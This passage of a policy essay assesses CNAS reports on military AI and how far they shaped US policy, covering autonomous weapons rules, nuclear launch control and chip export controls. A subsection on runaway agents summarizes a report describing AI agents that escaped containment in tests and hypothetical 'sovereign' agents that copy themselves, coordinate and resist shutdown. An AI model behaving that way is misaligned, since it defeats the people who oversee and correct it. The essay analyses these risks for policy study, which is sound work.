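Common standards for testing military AI are a response to the race to the bottom. Governments could explain how they test without revealing what a weapon can do, much as the United States promotes legal reviews of new weapons but keeps its own reviews private. However, a rival that learns to test properly will have better weapons. Horowitz and Scharre left governments to decide whether they would rather face reliable enemy systems or accident-prone ones. Accident-prone systems look worse in peacetime, since they could start a war that neither side wants, but once a war has begun, most commanders would probably prefer the enemy's weapons to fail.

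The most developed proposal is an "international autonomous incidents agreement", which would set rules for how uncrewed ships and aircraft behave. It could include advance notice of deployments and a hotline. Outsiders could often tell whether a drone was obeying the rules by watching what it does, even though they cannot inspect its code. One possible rule is a "shoot-second posture", under which an autonomous system would fire only after being fired at.

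Suppose countries A and B claim the same reef, and each sends an armed, uncrewed boat to patrol it. Both boats are out of radio contact and have orders to fire on anything that seems about to attack. B's boat swerves to avoid a fishing net. A's boat classifies the turn as the start of an attack and fires, and B's boat fires back. Each government learns that the other's boat has shot at its own, and neither can prove that it didn't order the attack.

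Now suppose both countries have announced that their boats will never fire first, and have programmed them accordingly. A's boat misreads the turn in the same way, but it is no longer programmed to shoot when it expects an attack, so both boats leave without firing. Neither government has much reason to break the rule, provided that both want to avoid a fight and that a boat can survive the first shot or something else can return fire.

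A small boat may well not survive the first shot, in which case whoever shoots first wins the encounter. The rule makes one kind of error harmless, but software could still mistake a flare or a collision for gunfire and fire back.

Submarines in the First World War are the strongest evidence against relying on such a rule. Under the old law of prize, navies could attack only certain ships and had to provide for the safety of the crews. A submarine had to surface to comply, which made it easy to attack, and it was far more effective if it stayed hidden. The rules did not adapt, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed. A drone that has to wait for the enemy's first shot is in much the same position as a submarine that has to surface. A shoot-second rule might therefore work on peacetime patrols, when losing a boat is better than starting a war, but it would probably not last long once fighting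 started.

Peacetime agreements can fail too. The United States and China signed agreements on encounters between their forces in 1998 and 2014, but the incidents continued. Horowitz and Scharre were somewhat encouraged that Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, proposed confidence-building measures on military AI in 2020 and cited the 1972 agreement as an example.

They also suggested marking autonomous systems with paint, lights or radio signals so that others could recognize them. But a marking is easy to fake, and many systems switch between more and less autonomous modes. Operators have sometimes misunderstood their own automated equipment, and a foreign crew would have even more trouble understanding it. If the crew trusted the marking but misread it, the result could be worse than having no marking.

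Another option is to keep autonomous systems out of certain places, such as demilitarised zones or the flight paths of airliners. This would help most in disputed areas, but it is also hardest to arrange there, because a country that withdraws its drones from a disputed reef may seem to be giving up its claim. The idea therefore suits areas where both sides already acknowledge the dispute and have some military rules in place.

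The main proposal for nuclear weapons is to require that a person make every decision to launch. That would rule out a "dead hand", an automatic system for retaliating after an enemy has killed the country's leaders. The Soviet Union reportedly developed a partly automated one called Perimeter. Leaders who are sure of retaliation can wait when a warning is unclear, but without that assurance they might launch on a false alarm for fear of losing their chance. A ban could therefore make a nervous nuclear state more dangerous. Cheating would matter less than in most agreements because states would probably sign only if they already kept people in charge of launches. For the same reason, the agreement might change very little.

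Human control of nuclear launch has nevertheless attracted more agreement than the other ideas. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees a growing international consensus behind it and cites the statement that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on in November 2024. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* treats that statement as a sign that even these two rivals share an interest in avoiding accidental war.

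### Later reports: China, nuclear weapons and runaway agents

CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023), by Jacob Stokes, Alexander Sullivan and Noah Greene, identified five ways in which military AI could raise the risk of war between the two countries. Autonomous systems, which were prominent in 2021, are only one of them. The others are AI's effects on decisions and information, on surveillance, and on command and communications, and the possibility that many separate improvements add up to a Chinese military advantage. The report treats such a shift in power towards China as a danger in itself, even without an accident.

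They therefore wanted Washington to hold back China's military AI and build up its own, while also negotiating confidence-building measures with Beijing. These aims conflict, because Chinese officials who see America trying to slow them down have more reason to hurry and less reason to discuss how they test their weapons. The paper recommends narrow restrictions that avoid "self-defeating steps", which would ease the problem without removing it.

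CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), which Stokes wrote with Colin Kahl, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Nicholas Lokker, extends the nuclear part of the argument to three powers because China has been enlarging its arsenal. It also considers risks beyond the launch decision. AI could change the nuclear balance or create "entanglement", in which AI-enabled conventional forces become linked to nuclear risks. For instance, a strike on a satellite that serves both conventional and nuclear forces could look like the start of a nuclear attack.

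They argue that the danger of any use of AI depends on what people still do, whether the AI is a single point of failure, and whether it helps attackers more than defenders. This improves on the 2021 proposal, because human control over the decision to launch would offer little protection if the president were relying on one faulty AI warning system. They therefore want the government to work out exactly how and when people should stay involved in every nuclear process, not only at launch.

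The most recent report, *Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control*, published in late October 2026, is about AI that no government controls. In March of that year, CNAS's *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* noted that AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, used to finish quickly with people still meaningfully involved, but now often work alone for long periods. That summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed that agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests. *Sovereign Agents* opens with those disclosures.

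In *Guilty On Two Counts*, the AI-written blog Hermes (2026) names the authors as Ben Hayum, Janet Egan and Caleb Withers and summarizes their main distinction. A "persistent" agent has escaped human control but still pursues a fixed task, while a "sovereign" agent pursues its own survival indefinitely. At a minimum, a sovereign agent has to keep itself running on some computer and be able to revise its own goals. More capable ones could also acquire resources, copy themselves, coordinate with other agents, resist shutdown and improve themselves.

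By that definition, the agents that escaped in 2026 were persistent but not sovereign. The incidents are good evidence that containment can fail, but much weaker evidence that an agent could support itself for long afterwards. Euronews put the alarming possibility in its headline, *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026). The paper's own wording is more careful about the present, though still confident about the future: "If sovereign agents are not already possible, they will be soon."

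In 2021 the fear was that a drone might be out of reach for a few hours or days, but a sovereign agent might stay out of reach forever, and no foreign ministry could negotiate on its behalf. Most of the remedies are therefore domestic. According to Hermes, the proposals are for AI companies to test for these abilities, for Congress to require incident reports and make those who release such agents liable for the harm, and for a public-private group to coordinate the response, modeled on the one that fought the Conficker computer worm in 2009.

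Governments would still need to talk to each other. If an American AI agent attacked a Chinese power grid, Chinese officials would have to decide whether the US government had ordered the attack, just as they would if a drone fired without orders. A hotline would let an American president deny ordering the attack, but Chinese officials would have to take the president's word for it.

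## What reached American policy, and how far CNAS can be credited

Several American policies since 2018 closely resemble CNAS recommendations. Congress tightened the screening of foreign investment, the Pentagon revised its rules on autonomous weapons, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. It is harder to show that CNAS had much influence on any of them.

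Evidence that CNAS influenced policy comes in four grades. The weakest is a resemblance between a policy and a CNAS recommendation, which proves little by itself because plenty of people in Washington were recommending the same things. A citation is somewhat better because it shows that someone in government knew of the report, though officials also cite work that supports what they have already decided. Stronger still is an author holding the office that makes the policy, but that person might have made the same choice without ever writing for a think tank. The best evidence is an official's acknowledgement that the work changed something. CNAS can point to many resemblances, some citations and several authors in office, but hardly any acknowledgements.

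In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Donald Trump told agencies to buy AI faster, fund research on making it robust, and collect more intelligence on foreign AI. CNAS recommended all three in a 2018 paper, but this overlap is weak evidence that the paper influenced the memorandum, since almost any administration that took AI seriously would want these things.

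### Authors in office

Robert Work had the most prominent position. While co-chairing CNAS's task force, he was vice chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in August 2018 and which issued its final report in March 2021. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Work and Eric Schmidt, the chair and a former head of Google, asked for $40 billion for AI research, perhaps $35 billion for chip factories, and a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House. The council resembled the national AI agency Work had called for when the task force launched. But Work was one of 15 commissioners, and he had been pressing the Pentagon to adopt AI since his time as deputy secretary, so his role is better evidence of his own influence than of CNAS's.

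Gregory Allen, a co-author of two of the 2018 reports, joined the Pentagon's Joint AI Center in 2019, became its director of strategy and policy, and left in 2022. The Pentagon adopted its ethical principles for AI in early 2020, while he was there. An outside panel, the Defense Innovation Board, had drafted them.

Michael Horowitz ran the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office from 2022 and left the department in 2024. He and Paul Scharre had described this route to influence in the 2021 stability report, writing that unofficial talks between experts are useful partly because some of the experts may later enter government and apply what they learned.

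There is less documentary evidence of CNAS's influence. In September 2018 the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory held a workshop on AI and strategic stability. Its reading list, Loss's *Annotated Bibliography for Workshop* (2018), included two of that summer's CNAS reports and an earlier one by Elsa Kania on China's military AI, along with work from RAND, Chatham House and many academics. Kania also testified in June 2019 to the commission that advises Congress on China. The reading list and testimony show that officials wanted to hear from CNAS, but not that they acted on what they heard.

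The closest thing to an acknowledgement of CNAS's influence concerns the Commission. At a CNAS event in March 2021, Scharre disclosed that he and Horowitz had been consultants to the Commission, and said he could not really take credit for its work. Horowitz was pleased that the commissioners had "picked up some of those ideas based on their own research", but added that they "wrote whatever they wanted" after asking for advice. This testimony is helpful and modest, but it comes from the advisers themselves. The notes to the online summary of the Commission's chapter on autonomous weapons cite no CNAS report, but the summary is too short to be a good guide to what the commissioners had read.

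### The recommendations of 2018

The last of the 2018 reports came out on 25 July, when much of what it recommended was already under way.

| CNAS recommendation | What the government did | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|
| A national AI strategy | Trump signed an executive order on AI in February 2019 | The White House had held an AI summit and made AI a research priority |
| Reform of foreign investment review | Congress passed a reform in August 2018 | Senators had introduced the bill in November 2017 |
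| Limits on exports of sensitive technology | Congress passed a new export control law in August 2018 | The House bill dated from February 2018 |
| Immigration rules that attract AI talent | Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visa applications for skilled workers in September 2025 | – |

The investment and export laws were part of that year's defence act. The House voted for the final text the day after CNAS published its report, and Trump signed it less than three weeks later. The same act created the Commission. CNAS could not have originated that idea either, because Representative Elise Stefanik had already introduced a bill for one, as the report mentions. The researchers may have influenced congressional staff in private before July, but the published report came too late to shape the act.

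The executive order is a more plausible case, since it came more than six months after the report. Trump told agencies to give AI priority in their research budgets, open more federal data to researchers and train workers, which fits several of the recommendations. But he provided no new money and did little about immigration, and CNAS had asked for action on both. CNAS also noted in the report that the administration was already planning how to keep the country's lead in AI, and the similarities alone do not show that the report influenced the order.

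### The rules on autonomous weapons

Pentagon Directive 3000.09 sets the rules for developing and using autonomous weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service 2026). Scharre led the working group that drafted it, according to his biography in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre 2022). Some of what he later wrote at CNAS about testing and human judgement therefore originated in government.

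The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, when Horowitz's office was responsible for the policy. He presented the new version to reporters and called it "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense. The revision clarified which offices do what, added a senior oversight group and took account of advances in AI. It did not prohibit any particular weapon. According to the Department of War's summary of the main requirements, commanders must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a weapon must have performed well under realistic conditions.

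The revised directive's insistence on realistic testing matches the 2021 stability report, but the 2012 version already required such testing, so the match is weak evidence of the report's influence. The directive would be unlikely to cite the report in any case, because Pentagon directives normally cite laws and other official documents. Horowitz, a CNAS author, held the relevant office, which is good evidence that he shaped the revision, but his own description of it implies a limit on how much he changed.

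The revised text may not last. Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered another update within 90 days, followed by a review every year. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected a week later that a rushed revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also argued that an enemy might trick an American weapon into causing such an incident so that an ally would stop letting American forces use its bases or airspace. Most of the CNAS work does not make this argument.

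The Pentagon replied to such worries, in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That overstates the rule, because "appropriate levels of human judgment" can mean that a commander decides to launch a weapon and lets it choose its targets within limits. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, wrote that people could not agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has moved ahead with the weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

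### The Political Declaration

In February 2023 the State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a list of non-binding commitments on matters such as testing, training and senior oversight. By November, 47 states had endorsed it, Vergun reported in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*.

The declaration is close to one of the options in the 2021 stability report. Horowitz and Scharre had written that a code of conduct would ideally include the major military powers, but a statement by like-minded countries would still have some value. They had also warned that a vague code might reduce the momentum for anything more specific. The Commission had also recommended working with allies on common standards for developing, testing and using such weapons. Horowitz was at the Pentagon when the declaration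 came out, though the State Department led the diplomacy. The case for crediting CNAS is a little stronger for the declaration than for the directive, because the declaration was a new policy and Horowitz was in a position to help with it. But the United States had been promoting principles of this kind since 2020, and the 2021 report itself used them as an example.

The process produced a plenary meeting and working groups, but according to Just Security it stopped when the administration changed in 2025. A parallel series of international summits on military AI has also lost support. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, the United States and China declined to sign the final document (Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, 2026). RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, counted 40 endorsements, compared with more than 60 at the previous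 summit (RSIS, 2026).

### Human control of nuclear weapons

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. CNAS's 2021 stability report had discussed an agreement among nuclear powers on that point. Although this looks like CNAS's greatest success, the order of events makes its credit seem much less certain.

American officers had stated the principle well before the report. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who commanded the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, said he wanted a "man in the loop" on the new B-21 bomber, particularly because it would carry nuclear weapons. In September 2019 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, head of the Joint AI Center, rejected an automatic system for nuclear retaliation and called the matter "the ultimate human decision". Official policy already required the president's explicit authorisation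 for any nuclear use.

Horowitz and Scharre quoted both generals in January 2021, but they introduced their list of measures by writing that they did not mean "to specifically advocate for any of these options". It would therefore be odd to credit them with successfully campaigning for those measures.

In March 2021, NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* urged the US government to affirm publicly that only people can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, to say so in its next Nuclear Posture Review, and to press Russia and China to do the same. The commissioners acknowledged that nobody could verify such promises. They reasoned that a country is tempted to automate its own launch decisions if it thinks a rival is doing so, and that even an unverified promise could weaken that temptation.

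Later events fit their plan quite closely. The Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for decisions on nuclear use. In May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to match the American, British and French commitments. Six months later Xi agreed to the Lima statement.

This sequence is better evidence of influence than a general resemblance, because the Commission had named the document to change and the governments to approach. But it points to the Commission more than to CNAS, whose part was limited to Work's vice-chairmanship and the advice Horowitz and Scharre gave as consultants. Horowitz's years at the Pentagon are another possible connection, although the president's staff handled the summit. No official involved appears to have said publicly that the 2021 report mattered. A negotiator's account could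 change this assessment, but for now the fairest conclusion is that CNAS helped keep an existing idea in circulation and explain why a rival might accept it.

The Lima statement is not a treaty and has no means of enforcement. Trump's 2026 memorandum also rescinded a Biden memorandum of October 2024 "and associated guidance". That guidance had forbidden agencies to use AI to take people out of nuclear launch decisions, and the unclassified text of the replacement does not mention nuclear weapons. The rescission removed one written safeguard that matched what the government had asked of China, but it does not hand any decision to a machine, because the president's authority over nuclear use rests on other rules.

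### Controls on chips

In 2018 CNAS called in general terms for limits on exports of sensitive technology. Its later researchers were much more specific and concentrated on AI chips. In October 2022 the Commerce Department imposed broad controls on selling advanced chips to China, and it tightened them a year later. CNAS supported the policy, but other researchers have a better claim to credit for it. Saif Khan, for example, had studied chip controls at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology before he joined the White House staff.

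CNAS's more distinctive work is on enforcement. In October 2023, Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald proposed that the government keep a registry of exported chips and inspect a random sample to check that they were still where the buyers said. In June 2025, they estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because little is known about the trade. Another CNAS report, by Onni Aarne, Fist and Caleb Withers in January 2024, proposed building security features into the chips themselves, which could help reveal where they are or limit how people use them.

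In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location. CNAS has a stronger claim to credit here than it did in 2018, because it had proposed such features more than a year before the bill. However, Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who backed the House version, had been promoting the idea himself. In January 2026 the House passed a separate bill to close a related gap, which lets Chinese companies use foreign data centres to rent chips they cannot legally buy.

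NVIDIA, a CNAS donor, objects to both the controls and the proposed features. In 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure, saying they had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips. He also said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting NVIDIA's products. David Reber, its chief security officer, warned that a built-in "kill switch" would give hackers a way to attack every customer at once.

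Aarne and his colleagues had anticipated the security objection, and argued that their approach would not need secret monitoring or back doors. That argument is reasonable for a simple location check, which can work without giving anyone the power to turn a chip off. It is less convincing for features that would limit what a chip can do, because whoever controls the limits becomes a target. The evidence on smuggling favours CNAS. In December 2025 federal prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of restricted NVIDIA chips. Huang's point about Chinese competition is harder to dismiss, although China was spending heavily on its own chip industry long before the controls.

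The executive branch has not consistently supported limits on chip exports. In January 2025, shortly before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule that would have limited chip exports to most of the world. Trump's officials announced four months later that they would rescind it, and Trump then allowed NVIDIA to sell its H200 chip to China. CNAS's researchers may have won over more people in Congress than in the White House, which has the power to approve the sales.

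### Proposals that went nowhere

The most original ideas in the 2021 stability report have had the least success. The proposed autonomous incidents agreement has not led to a treaty. Even the Commission, which took advice from both authors, left it out of the five recommendations in its chapter on autonomous weapons and asked instead for talks that might later produce something similar. Governments have not agreed on how to mark autonomous craft or which areas to keep them out of.

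The report also discussed a ban on putting nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed submarines or aircraft. As far as Horowitz and Scharre at CNAS knew, no country had done this, so the nuclear powers could have agreed to the ban without giving up any weapons, but they have not.
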